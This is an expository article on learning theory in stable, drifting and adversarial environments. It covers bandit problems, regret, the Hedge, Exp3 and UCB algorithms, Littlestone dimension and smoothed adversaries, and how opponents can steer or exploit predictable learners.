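# Learning in stable, changing and adversarial environments

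## Stable, changing and adversarial environments

Learning from experience means using past observations to make better predictions or choices later. The learner may be an animal, a person, a firm or a computer program. Statisticians, psychologists, biologists and computer scientists study this in largely separate literatures. Past observations help any learner only to the extent that the process that produced them stays the same. The odds on a die stay the same from throw to throw, consumer tastes last for a while, and an opponent at cards may change his play because someone has begun to predict it.

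### Three kinds of environment

An environment is *stationary* if its statistical rules do not change over time. The simplest case is a series of independent draws from one fixed distribution, known as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) draws. Repeated throws of the same die are an example, whether the die is fair or loaded. Single outcomes in a stationary environment can still be unpredictable because they vary randomly. This variation is called *noise*, or stochasticity in many papers.

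In a *non-stationary* environment the rules change, though not in response to the learner. An abrupt change is a *change point*, as when a new bridge opens and journey times fall overnight. A gradual change is *drift*, and Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, name weather, finance and consumer preferences as fields where data drift. *Volatility* is how fast or how often the rules change. A learner can easily confuse it with noise. Herce Castañón, Cardoso-Leite and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal learning under structural environmental uncertainty reveals inherent learning trade-offs*, give the example of a listener who turns on the radio partway through an unknown jazz piece and tries to guess the next notes. An unexpected note may mean that one musician is varying a theme, or that a second musician has taken over. The listener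 should keep the current guess about the melody in the first case and drop it in the second.

In an *adversarial* environment, someone or something may choose the inputs or outcomes to make the learner fail. The adversary need not be real. In mathematics it is mostly a device for reasoning about the worst case, and Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes adversarial payoffs as arbitrary ones, "as if" an adversary had picked them to fool the algorithm. A guarantee that holds against such an adversary also holds in any milder environment. Adversarial and drifting environments can overlap, since Slivkins also lists constrained adversaries, which can change each payoff only slightly per round or only a few times in total.

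An *oblivious* adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance. An *adaptive* adversary reacts to what the learner does, like an interrogator who picks each question after hearing the last answer. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012), the loss in a round depends only on the learner's current action when the adversary is oblivious, and on the entire history of actions when it is adaptive.

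The technical term "adaptive adversary" includes many environments that react to the learner without being hostile. Slivkins mentions website visitors who get used to a new layout and then dislike the old one, and shoppers who try a product at a discount and later pay full price. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) singles out environments that respond to the learner in a known, deterministic way, and suggests that many real prediction problems are like this.

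### Bandits, regret and the learning rate

Much of the theory concerns the *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the payoff of the one it chose. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", which look identical but pay out at different rates. A news site that shows each visitor one headline faces the same problem. It learns whether the visitor clicked on that headline, but not whether they would have clicked on another. So the site has to show some visitors headlines that look inferior in order to find out whether one of them is better.

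*Regret* measures a learner's performance as its total loss minus the total loss of the best single option in hindsight. Suppose a gambler plays ten rounds, choosing between two machines each time, and loses five rounds. Playing only machine A would have lost three rounds and playing only machine B six, so the regret is 5 − 3 = 2. *Dynamic regret* compares the learner with the best option in each round. If there was only one round in which both machines would have lost, the gambler's dynamic regret is 5 − 1 = 4. Dynamic regret is more informative when the environment changes, but it is much harder to keep low.

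Both measures become unreliable when the environment reacts to the learner. Arora and colleagues construct an adversary who remembers only the learner's first move. If that move was option A, the learner loses one point in every later round whatever they do; otherwise, they lose nothing in later rounds. A learner who opens with A loses 99 points in 100 rounds but has zero regret, because every option within a given round leads to the same loss. Had they played B throughout, they would have lost nothing. Arora and colleagues therefore define *policy regret*, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have been had the learner played differently from the start and the adversary responded to that. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that some sequences of play keep policy regret low while ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and that others do the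 reverse, so policy regret is not just a stricter version of ordinary regret.

The *learning rate* is the fraction of each prediction error by which a learner moves its estimate. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.50 and it rains, which counts as 1, the error is 0.50. With a learning rate of 0.1 the new estimate is 0.55, and with a rate of 0.5 it is 0.75. With a high rate, the estimate adjusts quickly but also fluctuates more. The learner's memory is also shorter, because each update shrinks the weight of all earlier observations by a fraction equal to the learning rate.

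### How much of the past to keep

How long should the memory be? Consider a learner who wants to know the current probability of some yes-or-no event and estimates it by averaging the last n outcomes. Two errors pull in opposite directions. The first is noise. A single yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 0.25, and averaging n of them divides this by n. The second is lag. If the probability drifts steadily in one direction by d per round, an average over n rounds reflects the state of things about n/2 rounds ago, so it is off by about dn/2. The squared error is then roughly

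0.25/n + (dn/2)².

The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives n³ = 0.5/d². For a drift of 0.001 per round the best window is about 79 outcomes, and for a drift of 0.01 it is about 17. The square root of the formula gives the typical error of each window:

| Drift per round | Typical error, window of 17 | Typical error, window of 79 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (stationary) | 0.12 | 0.06 |
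| 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Using too long a window when drift is fast is a worse mistake than using too short a window when drift is slow. The first raises the error from 0.15 to 0.40, and the second from 0.07 to 0.12. A probability estimate that is typically off by 0.40 is close to worthless. Even with the best window, the error roughly doubles when drift is ten times as fast. A window of 79 corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.025, and a window of 17 to about 0.11.

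Mazzetto and Upfal describe the same balance between statistical error and drift error for a broad class of learning problems. The best window is again inversely proportional to the drift to the power 2/3, so with ten times the drift it is between four and five times shorter. The best window is also longer when the learner chooses among a richer family of rules. The exponent depends on how the world changes. Lee, Flack and Krakauer (2023), in *Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction*, model an organism that blends a noisy current reading with its stored estimate, in a world whose rule flips abruptly from time to time. Averaging makes the estimate more precise between flips but leaves it outdated for a while after each one. They find that the best memory length grows with the square root of the typical time between flips, so if that time is a hundred times longer, the best memory is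 only ten times longer.

All this assumes that the learner knows d, which it usually does not. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) points out that the learner cannot even estimate the drift error from the data when each round yields a single observation. Mazzetto and Upfal's procedure gets around this by comparing the most recent stretch of data with a stretch twice as long, and it keeps doubling while the two roughly agree. If the data turn out to be i.i.d., the learner loses almost no accuracy by using this procedure.

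### Why an opponent is not just faster drift

A learner fails if it treats an adversary as an extreme case of change and responds with a very short memory. The game of matching pennies shows why. Two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. If the sides match, the first player takes both coins; otherwise, the second player does. The first player therefore wins by predicting the second player's choice.

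Suppose the first player is a learner who guesses whichever side came up more often in the last three rounds. An opponent who knows this can show two heads, then two tails, and keep repeating the pattern, and the learner will guess wrong every round. After heads, heads, tails, the learner guesses heads and sees tails; after heads, tails, tails, it guesses tails and sees heads. Heads come up exactly half the time throughout, so a better-chosen window would find no drift in their frequency. A shorter memory does not help either, because a learner who always guesses the last outcome is wrong every round if the opponent alternates heads and tails.

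An adversary who knows a deterministic rule can make it lose every round. The rule turns the record of past rounds into one definite guess, so the adversary can work out the guess and show the other side. Slivkins gives the general result that any deterministic algorithm choosing among K options can lose all T rounds while the best single option loses at most T/K of them. In matching pennies over 100 rounds, the learner can lose all 100, while the better of always guessing heads and always guessing tails loses at most 50. Even an oblivious adversary, who does not react to the learner's guesses, can do this, because a deterministic rule lets the adversary compute the whole sequence before the first round.

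Tossing a fair coin removes the opponent's advantage. Whatever side the opponent shows, the coin matches it with probability one half, so the expected loss over 100 rounds is 50, provided the opponent cannot see the toss beforehand. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) explains why the coin has to be fair. A player who shows tails 40 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.2 pennies per round to an opponent who exploits the bias, and any other departure from one half also leads to an expected loss against such an opponent. When both players toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

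The coin also has to be actually unpredictable. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) studies players who stretch a few random bits over many rounds. It proves that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient opponent can profitably predict any efficient player who uses fewer random bits than there are rounds. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.

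People are bad at choosing at random. Machines built to play penny-matching look for regularities in how a person responds to winning and losing, and predict that the person will respond the same way next time. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) report in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* that D. W. Hagelbarger's early machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays. That is only 53 per cent, but it is about 320 wins above half, and luck alone would seldom produce more than 100 above half. Their own program also tracks how many steps ahead the person seems to be reasoning, and it beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

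The drawback of this kind of protection is that a fair coin wins only half the time against any opponent, even one who always shows heads. To do better, a player has to notice that the opponent is not random, and Pavlovic and colleagues argue that this can be arbitrarily hard. Counting heads and tails will not reveal that an opponent is alternating between them. Counting pairs will, but it misses other patterns. A sequence made by writing out 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary passes every such frequency test in the long run, even though it is trivial to predict.

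### The cost of each mistake

Treating a stable world as hostile wastes data. Suppose the other player is a mechanism that shows heads 90 per cent of the time. A learner who works this out and guesses heads loses about 10 rounds in 100, while one who keeps tossing a coin for safety loses about 50. Treating a stable world as volatile is a milder form of the same error. After 1,000 outcomes from a fixed process, a learner who averages them all has a typical error of about 0.016, compared with 0.12 for one who uses only the last 17.

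The opposite mistake invites exploitation. Against an opponent who has learned the rule, the deterministic predictor loses 100 rounds where the coin would have lost 50. The opponent may also behave well for a time to gain trust. Suppose a learner trusts a partner as long as more than half of the last 79 dealings were honest. After a spotless record, it takes 40 betrayals for the learner to stop trusting the partner. With a window of 17 it takes only nine, but nine honest dealings then win the trust back, and the partner can start betraying the learner again. Each memory length that would suit some rate of drift exposes the learner to different losses against an opponent who knows it.

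Herce Castañón and colleagues find two related trade-offs in non-adversarial environments. They analyse idealised learners who predict a sequence of symbols without knowing how noisy or volatile its source is. Learners who expect stability eventually perform better while one rule lasts, but they can fail to notice when it is replaced. Learners who expect little noise quickly identify a rule and notice when it switches, but if a single rule is noisy, they see switches that never happened and may never settle on a rule. These results are about ideal reasoners and do not show whether people behave this way.

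Coin-tossing and naive averaging are the two extremes. Some algorithms randomise and learn at the same time, and they have proven regret bounds even against an adversary, so the choice between safety and learning is less sharp than it appears in the penny game.

### Kinds of evidence

Theorems can establish how much a learner must lose against a given class of adversary, whether any test can separate chance from design, and how fast a learner can notice a change, but not which assumptions fit a particular market or battlefield. Decision theorists argue about what an agent should do under Knightian uncertainty, when it has no probabilities it can trust. They can show that a rule of choice has troubling consequences, but their arguments seldom produce agreement on which principle to give up.

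Forecasting comparisons test simple rules against complex models on records of real events. They show which methods have worked despite changes that nobody designed, mostly in series without an opponent. In laboratory experiments with people and animals, the experimenter controls the noise and volatility, knows the best possible response, and can measure how far the subjects fall short of it. A computer opponent that learns can then test how exploitable they are. Evolution experiments cover a longer timescale, on which selection may favour either learning or a fixed response. Researchers can run the same artificial agent through stable, shifted and hostile versions of one task, which is hardly possible with a person, who remembers the earlier version. Systems in use, such as spam and fraud filters, operate with real stakes and are subject to drift and deliberate evasion at the same time,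 so it is often difficult to tell which caused a given failure.

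## Theorems on learning against an opponent

In matching pennies, a learner who tosses a fair coin loses half the rounds on average against any opponent, while one who follows a fixed rule can lose every round. A third method does almost as well as the coin against any opponent, and can also exploit one who shows heads 90 per cent of the time. It requires no assumptions about how the data arise, and a theorem bounds in advance how much a learner can lose by using it.

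### The Hedge algorithm

The method is *Hedge*, also called multiplicative weights. The learner has N options, which may be actions, forecasters or whole prediction rules. Every option suffers a loss between 0 and 1 in each round, and the learner sees all N losses afterwards. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives the steps:

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. Pick an option at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
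3. Observe the losses of all the options.
4. Multiply each option's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss that option has just suffered and η is a positive number.
5. Return to step 2 for the next round.

Papers also call η a learning rate, but here it sets how quickly the learner moves probability towards the options with better records, rather than the fraction of a prediction error used to update an estimate.

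*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example with payoffs instead of losses, in which an option's weight doubles each time it pays 1. Suppose option A pays in rounds one and two, and option B pays in rounds three and four. The learner picks the paying option with probability 1/2, 2/3, 1/5 and 1/3 in the four rounds, so its expected total payoff is 1.7, compared with 2 for always picking A or always picking B.

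*MetaCURL* (2024) states the guarantee. If η is √(8 ln N / T), the regret after T rounds is at most

√((T/2) ln N).

With 10,000 rounds and 10 options, η is about 0.043 and the expected regret is at most about 107. If the best of ten forecasters makes 2,000 errors, a learner who didn't know in advance which was best can expect to make at most about 2,107. The bound holds even if the adversary knows the algorithm and reacts to every past pick, as long as it cannot foresee the next random draw. The bound grows slowly with the number of options, N, because it depends only on the logarithm of N, and with a million options it is about 263.

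In the penny game, the two options are "always heads" and "always tails". Over 100 rounds, the bound is about 6. The better option never loses more than 50 rounds, so Hedge's expected loss is at most 56 against any opponent. Against the mechanism that shows heads 90 times in 100, Hedge's expected loss is at most 16, while the coin's is 50.

### Why the bound holds

The proof tracks the options' total weight, which starts at N. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) uses the same approach to prove a related bound.

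The final total weight is at least the best option's weight, e^(−ηL\*), where L\* is that option's total loss.

The total weight also cannot be too large if the learner has lost a lot. Take a round in which the learner's expected loss is m. If every option had lost exactly m, the total would have shrunk by the factor e^(−ηm). In fact some options lost more and some less, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that this spread adds at most η²/8 to the exponent. Over T rounds the total is therefore at most N·e^(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is the learner's total expected loss. Combining the two limits and taking logarithms gives

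L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term accounts for the loss from starting out ignorant, and it falls as η rises. Raising η also makes the learner overreact more to single rounds, which increases the second term. The recommended η makes the two terms equal, at about 54 each in the example with 10,000 rounds.

This choice of η requires the learner to know T in advance. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, shrinks η over the rounds and proves a bound of √(T ln N) that doesn't require the learner to know T. In the example, the bound rises from 107 to 152.

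No algorithm can improve much on Hedge's guarantee. If the opponent in the penny game tosses a fair coin 100 times, every learner expects to lose 50 rounds. But heads and tails seldom come out exactly even, so the better of the two fixed options loses only about 46 on average. An average regret of about 4 rounds is therefore unavoidable, and Hedge guarantees at most 6. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) describes Hedge's rate as minimax-optimal, which means that no algorithm has a better worst case except by a constant factor.

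The purpose of the randomness is easier to see in a different algorithm. Hartline notes that a learner who always picks the option with the best record so far does as well as possible with independent draws. But an adversary can change which option leads in every round and leave that learner with nothing. The algorithm still picks the leader, but it gives each option a random head start before the first round, so the adversary no longer knows which option is ahead. The head starts must be large enough that one round seldom changes the leader, and small enough not to hide a better option for long. Hartline shows that head starts of the right size give regret of the same order as Hedge's. One set of head starts is enough against an oblivious adversary, but an adaptive adversary could infer them from the learner's picks, so the learner has to draw new ones each round.

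### When the learner sees only one payoff

Hedge uses the losses of options that the learner did not pick, which the learner never sees in a bandit problem. The *Exp3* algorithm estimates them instead. It records zero for every option it did not try, and divides the payoff of the option it did try by the probability of trying it. If it picks an option with probability 0.2 and receives 1, it records 5. Since it picks that option one time in five, the estimate is right on average. Exp3 then gives these estimates to Hedge in place of real payoffs. It also makes a small share of its picks uniformly at random, so that no option's probability gets too small. Otherwise, a payoff from an option with a probability of 0.001 would be multiplied by 1,000 and outweigh everything else.

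Hartline reports a regret bound of 2.63·√(KT ln K) for K options and T rounds. For 10 options and 10,000 rounds, that is about 1,260, nearly twelve times the bound for a learner who sees the result of every option each round. K appears as a factor under the square root, not only inside a logarithm, because the learner gets information about one option per round instead of all K.

With independent draws, a learner can do much better. The standard algorithm, *UCB* (upper confidence bound), takes each option's average payoff so far, adds a margin for uncertainty that shrinks each time the option is tried, and picks the option with the highest sum. If an option's average payoff is lower than the best one's by Δ, UCB keeps trying it until its margin is smaller than Δ, which takes on the order of (ln T)/Δ² tries. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so the option adds roughly (ln T)/Δ in total. If the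 number of rounds rises from 10,000 to a million, ln T grows by half, while √T grows tenfold.

UCB achieves this by relying on its averages. It is deterministic, so an adversary can exploit it. Some newer algorithms, including one by Hu and colleagues for learners that see all the losses, come close to the best rate in both settings.

### What an adversary costs in classification

Hedge's bound depends on ln N, so it is useless to a learner choosing among infinitely many rules. Most types of classifier include infinitely many rules. The simplest is the threshold rule, which labels a number "high" if it exceeds a cut-off and "low" otherwise, as a doctor might with a blood test. The cut-off can be any number between 0 and 1.

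With independent draws, whether a learner can master a class of rules depends on the class's *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, define it as the size of the largest set of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1, because a single point can come out high or low depending on the cut-off, but no cut-off labels the smaller of two points high and the larger one low. A learner can master any class with a finite VC dimension from independent draws, so it can learn threshold rules even though there are infinitely many cut-offs. For example, suppose the points and the true cut-off are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner always uses the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the cut-off. It then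 makes about three errors on average in the first 1,000 rounds.

Now an adversary chooses the points and the labels, starting with the point 0.5. If the learner answers "high", the adversary says the correct label is "low", which means that the cut-off is at 0.5 or above. It then asks about 0.75. If the learner answers "low", the adversary says "high", which puts the cut-off between 0.5 and 0.75, and the next question is 0.625. The adversary can contradict every answer this way because each label halves the interval of possible cut-offs but never empties it. After 1,000 rounds the learner has made 1,000 errors, even though some cut-off fits all the labels.

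A learner that randomises its predictions can halve its regret but not eliminate it. If the adversary chooses each label by tossing a coin, the learner is wrong half the time on average whatever it does, so its expected regret over 1,000 rounds is 500.

The *Littlestone dimension* measures how long an adversary can keep up this kind of game. The adversary's questions form a tree in which each question depends on the answers before it. The dimension is the depth of the deepest tree for which every possible sequence of answers fits some rule in the class. With only 1,024 possible cut-offs, the deepest tree would have a depth of 10, and the adversary would run out of questions after ten rounds. A continuum of cut-offs allows trees of any depth, so the dimension is infinite.

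Learning against an unrestricted adversary is possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension of the class of rules is finite. For example, the class of rules that label at most k points positive has Littlestone dimension k. Blanchard and Kpotufe call the classes with finite dimension "somewhat contrived". Linear classifiers, which separate two groups by a line or a plane and are among the most widely used, have infinite Littlestone dimension even when each data point is a single real number and the classifier is a threshold.

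### Adversaries who cannot aim exactly

By round 50, the bisection trick requires the adversary to place its point inside an interval about 10⁻¹⁵ wide. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018), in *Online Learning*, prove that linear classifiers become learnable when random noise is added to the adversary's points before they reach the learner, even if the noise is exponentially small.

Later work uses a more general definition, in which an adversary is *σ-smooth* if it must draw each input from a distribution whose density is never more than 1/σ times the uniform density. With σ = 0.01, the adversary must spread each input over at least one per cent of the range. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020) explains that this ends the bisection because, once the interval of uncertainty is narrower than a fraction σ of the range,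 the adversary can no longer be sure of placing an input inside it.

Suppose the learner is predicting thresholds and some cut-off fits all the labels. If it always guesses by the middle of the interval of possible cut-offs, each error at least halves that interval. After 17 errors, the interval is shorter than 0.00001. With σ = 0.01, each later question falls inside it with a probability of at most 0.001, which adds at most one expected error over 1,000 rounds. The smooth adversary therefore causes at most about 18 errors, compared with 1,000 for the unrestricted one.

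An adaptive adversary makes the general proof harder, because each distribution it picks can depend on everything that has happened so far. The 2020 bound relied on a measure of complexity that can be infinite even for classes with a small VC dimension. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, removed this restriction. They show that the inputs from a smooth adaptive adversary can be hidden among a larger number of independent uniform draws, on the order of 1/σ for each round. If many of the adversary's inputs fall in some troublesome region, then at least as many of the uniform draws do too, and standard statistics limits how often that happens. Up to logarithmic factors in T, the regret for a class with VC dimension d grows as follows:

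| Source of the inputs | Growth of regret |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | √(Td) |
| Smooth adaptive adversary | √(Td ln(1/σ)) |
| Unrestricted adversary | √(T × Littlestone dimension) |

Since σ enters through a logarithm, an adversary that can target its questions a hundred times more precisely (σ = 0.0001 instead of 0.01) raises this rate by only about 40 per cent. The adversary can still choose any labels it likes. Rakhlin and colleagues found that in an earlier setting, the difficulty likewise depends on how the adversary chooses the questions, regardless of how it chooses the labels.

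Smoothness is a realistic assumption for physical measurements, where some error is inevitable, but a poor one for messages typed to get past a filter, where the sender controls every character.

Blanchard and Kpotufe ask more generally which restrictions on an adversary make learning possible. They let the adversary draw each input from any distribution in a permitted set. If the set contains every distribution, the adversary is unrestricted, and if it contains only one, the inputs are independent draws. Suppose the adversary can only switch among five fixed distributions. None of them gives any region more than five times the probability that their average gives it, so the adversary is smooth relative to that average, with σ = 0.2, and learning is possible.

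Learnability depends on the inputs about which two rules disagree, because an adversary can cause regret only by placing inputs there. For an oblivious adversary, the analysis uses a tree like Littlestone's, but each node is a region of disagreement to which some permitted distribution assigns probability at least ε. A class with finite VC dimension is learnable if and only if, for every ε > 0, the depth of these trees is bounded. For an adaptive adversary, the analysis uses regions from which the adversary can force k more rounds that add to the learner's regret. Learning is possible if and only if k is bounded for every ε > 0.

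Whether the adversary is oblivious or adaptive matters for some classes and not for others. Blanchard and Kpotufe give classes of VC dimension 1 in which an adaptive adversary defeats learners that could succeed against an oblivious one. For linear classifiers, the same restrictions make learning possible against both, though perhaps at different speeds. A single algorithm for linear classifiers also works under every restriction that permits learning, without needing the restriction as input. Most of Blanchard and Kpotufe's procedures are too slow to run in practice, because they were designed to prove what is possible.

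### An answer to Hume

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that nobody can justify induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic alone cannot justify it, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. Defending induction on the grounds that it has worked so far is circular, because this assumes that past success is a guide to future success. Hedge's guarantee is relevant to Hume's problem because it holds for every possible sequence of events, including those in which the future is nothing like the past.

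The philosopher Gerhard Schurz bases an answer to Hume on guarantees of this kind. He imagines a *meta-inductivist*, who watches every available method of prediction and weights each by its past success, much as Hedge does. The methods may include science, astrology and a crystal ball. The regret bound ensures that in the long run the meta-inductivist predicts about as well as whichever method is best. This justifies meta-induction by mathematics alone, without proving that induction will succeed. Schurz then observes that scientific induction has so far predicted better than its rivals, so a meta-inductivist should rely on it now. The argument is not circular, because the justification for using track records does not itself rest on a track record.

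The main objection is that the guarantee is only relative. If every method starts to fail tomorrow, the meta-inductivist will fail too, and nothing in the theorem makes this unlikely. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the sun to rise. Schurz replies that Hume was right that no such reason is available in advance. But people who have to predict anyway still need to choose a method, and for that choice it is enough to know that no available alternative will do better in the long run. This reply seems right, but it justifies using induction without establishing how confident anyone should be in its predictions.

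The bound is also limited to a finite list of methods. This limit matters in the threshold game, where the learner competes with infinitely many simple rules and falls behind the best of them in round after round. Schurz rightly responds that real people can only compare finitely many methods, but the guarantee then depends on which methods someone has thought of.

### What low regret leaves out

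Hedge's guarantee only limits how much more the learner loses than the best single option. If the best of ten options loses 6,000 rounds out of 10,000, Hedge may lose 6,107 and still meet its guarantee. The learner therefore needs at least one good option to benefit from the bound. The bound is also of little use when the best option keeps changing, and dynamic regret is the better measure in that case.

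Against an adaptive adversary, low regret may not be a good sign. Arora and colleagues describe a learner that finds an action to which the adversary always responds by making every option lose in the next round. By repeating this action, the learner keeps its regret close to zero without choosing well, because it makes all the alternatives look equally bad.

Policy regret avoids this problem, but no algorithm can keep it low against every adversary. Any learner with K options has some opening move that it makes with probability at least 1/K. If an adversary reacts only to the opening move, and punishes that one in every later round, the expected policy regret over T rounds is at least about T/K. Randomising does not help, because the learner cannot take back its first move.

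Arora and colleagues also describe an attack on Exp3. The adversary runs its own copy of the algorithm and sets each option's loss equal to the probability that the copy currently gives that option. The option Exp3 is most likely to choose therefore has the largest loss, so Exp3's probabilities even out and it keeps losing about 1/K per round. A player who stuck to one option would lose much less, because the copy would lower that option's probability and therefore its loss.

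A learner can do better if the adversary reacts only to the last m moves. The learner can then hold each choice for a batch of rounds longer than m and treat the batch's average loss as a single observation. Only the first m rounds of a batch still reflect what the learner did before, so the average mostly reflects the loss the learner would incur by always making that choice. The best batch length grows with the cube root of T. With this method, Arora and colleagues obtain policy regret of order T^(2/3) for bandit problems, compared with √T for ordinary regret. Hu and colleagues suggest instead letting the adversary remember everything but capping how strongly its losses can depend on the past.

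### Steering a predictable learner

An opponent may pursue its own goals without caring whether the learner fails. Hartline analyses a game in which such an opponent, the leader, exploits a learner with low regret. Each cell of the table gives the leader's payoff first and the learner's second.

| Leader's move | Learner: Left | Learner: Middle | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
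| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Down while the learner plays Right. If the leader always played Down, the learner would discover that Middle gives it a payoff of 1, and the leader would lose 2 per round. The most the leader can earn from any fixed mixture of Up and Down, once the learner has found its best response, is 0. Economists call this maximum the *Stackelberg value*.

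The leader can do much better by changing its behaviour at the right time. Suppose it plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500, against a learner who picks whichever option has the highest total so far. During the first half, the learner plays Left and collects 50 points, while the total for Middle falls to −500. When the leader switches to Down, Left loses its lead after 50 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best reply, but its total is −450 and takes the remaining 450 rounds to climb back to 0, so the learner stays on Right to the end. The leader earns 900 points, and the learner finishes with 0.

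The learner's regret is also 0, because neither Middle nor Right would have earned more over the whole game, and Left would have earned −450. Hedge shifts its probabilities gradually instead of jumping, but it otherwise behaves in much the same way, and the same strategy exploits it. Hartline also recounts a result by Braverman and colleagues about a seller whose buyer uses this type of algorithm. By varying the price over time, the seller can extract everything the goods are worth to the buyer, which is more than a monopolist could earn from a fixed price.

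*Swap regret* measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing one of its options with another in every round where it used the first. In the example, replacing Right with Middle would have gained 450 points. An algorithm with low swap regret starts a new record when it begins to play Right, and that record soon shows that Middle would score more. Hartline proves that, in the long run, a leader cannot get more than the Stackelberg value against any learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. One way to build such a learner is to run a separate copy of Hedge for each of the K options, with each copy handling the rounds in which the learner uses that option. This multiplies the regret bound by about √K, which is roughly three for ten options. The protection can also take many rounds to appear, since in some games even a tiny remaining swap regret can greatly increase the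 leader's payoff.

The protection does not automatically extend to groups of learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers an online marketplace where each seller uses a pricing algorithm and the marketplace's owner tries to profit from how those algorithms learn. Even if every seller has low swap regret, the owner may gain by manipulating them together. The paper gives algorithms that prevent this if all the sellers adopt them, but the sellers have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. It also proves that no fast method of preventing such manipulation exists for games in general, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

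A leader has to know a good deal about a learner to manipulate it. The leader in Hartline's game knew the learner's payoffs and could predict when the learner would switch. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) study a leader who does not know the payoffs and wants to bring the learner to the Stackelberg outcome. They prove that this is impossible if the leader knows only that the learner has low regret. They also analyse two cases in which the leader knows what type of algorithm the learner uses. Steering is possible in both, because the leader can work out the learner's payoffs from its moves.

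## Theorems on telling chance from an opponent

UCB does well with random payoffs but can lose every round to an adversary. Exp3 is safe against an adversary but learns slowly when payoffs are random. A learner that knew which environment it faced could choose between them. Otherwise, it can try to infer the environment from its payoffs, or use an algorithm that does well in both cases without identifying the environment.

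### Friends and foes

A long losing streak is poor evidence of hostility, because a machine that pays badly produces one too. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) instead classifies environments by how they react to the agent's private strategy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent chooses rather than the choices themselves. An adversarial environment uses information about the strategy to lower the agent's payoffs, a friendly one uses it to raise them, and an indifferent one does not respond to it.

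In the main example, a two-armed bandit hides a reward behind one arm in each round, and the agent gets it by pulling that arm. One agent tosses a fair coin for 1,000 rounds. Another follows a fixed rule that pulls each arm 500 times. Both pull the two arms about equally often, so they earn about the same from an indifferent bandit. But a bandit that can anticipate the fixed rule can move the reward away from the arm the agent will pull next, or to it.

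Ortega and Legg describe both sides with one objective function:

J = E[U] − (1/α)·KL(P_agent ‖ Q_agent) − (1/β)·KL(P_env ‖ Q_env)

U is the agent's payoff. Q is how each side would play if it knew nothing about the other, and P is how it actually plays. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from Q, so the last two terms are the costs of departing from habit. The agent chooses its P to make J as large as possible. The environment also maximises J if β is positive, but minimises it if β is negative. The further β is from zero, the further the environment can depart from its habits. The environment's best reply to a given strategy is to put the reward in place z with a probability proportional to

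Q(z)·e^(βU(z)),

where U(z) is the agent's expected payoff if the reward is at z.

The four bandits in the example all put the reward behind arm 2 in 60 per cent of rounds by habit. The formula then gives these chances that a pull will pay:

| Bandit | β | Coin, arm 1 | Coin, arm 2 | Fixed rule, arm 1 | Fixed rule, arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
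| Adversarial | −1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

An agent that chooses by tossing a coin gets the same payoffs from all four bandits. This protects the agent from a hostile bandit, but it also prevents the agent from learning which kind of bandit it faces. To find out, the agent has to play predictably some of the time, which lowers its payoffs if the bandit is hostile.

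The table also suggests a test, which is to compare how often the same arm pays under different strategies. Arm 1 pays 40 per cent of the time when a coin chooses it and 20 per cent when a fixed rule does. If the reward's location depends on the strategy even among rounds with the same pull, the environment must have some information about the strategy.

This criterion differs from the distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries. An oblivious adversary that computes its whole sequence from the learner's rule is a foe, because a different rule would have led to a different sequence. An environment that drifts independently of the learner is indifferent, however much the learner loses.

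An agent that wrongly assumes its environment is indifferent can choose badly even when the environment is friendly. Ortega and Legg computed the best strategy for a bandit with four arms, where the arm with the highest average payoff also had the least variable payoffs. If the bandit is indifferent, the agent should pull that arm. As the bandit becomes friendlier, the best choice shifts to arms with more variable payoffs, because the bandit can raise their averages with a smaller change to its usual behavior.

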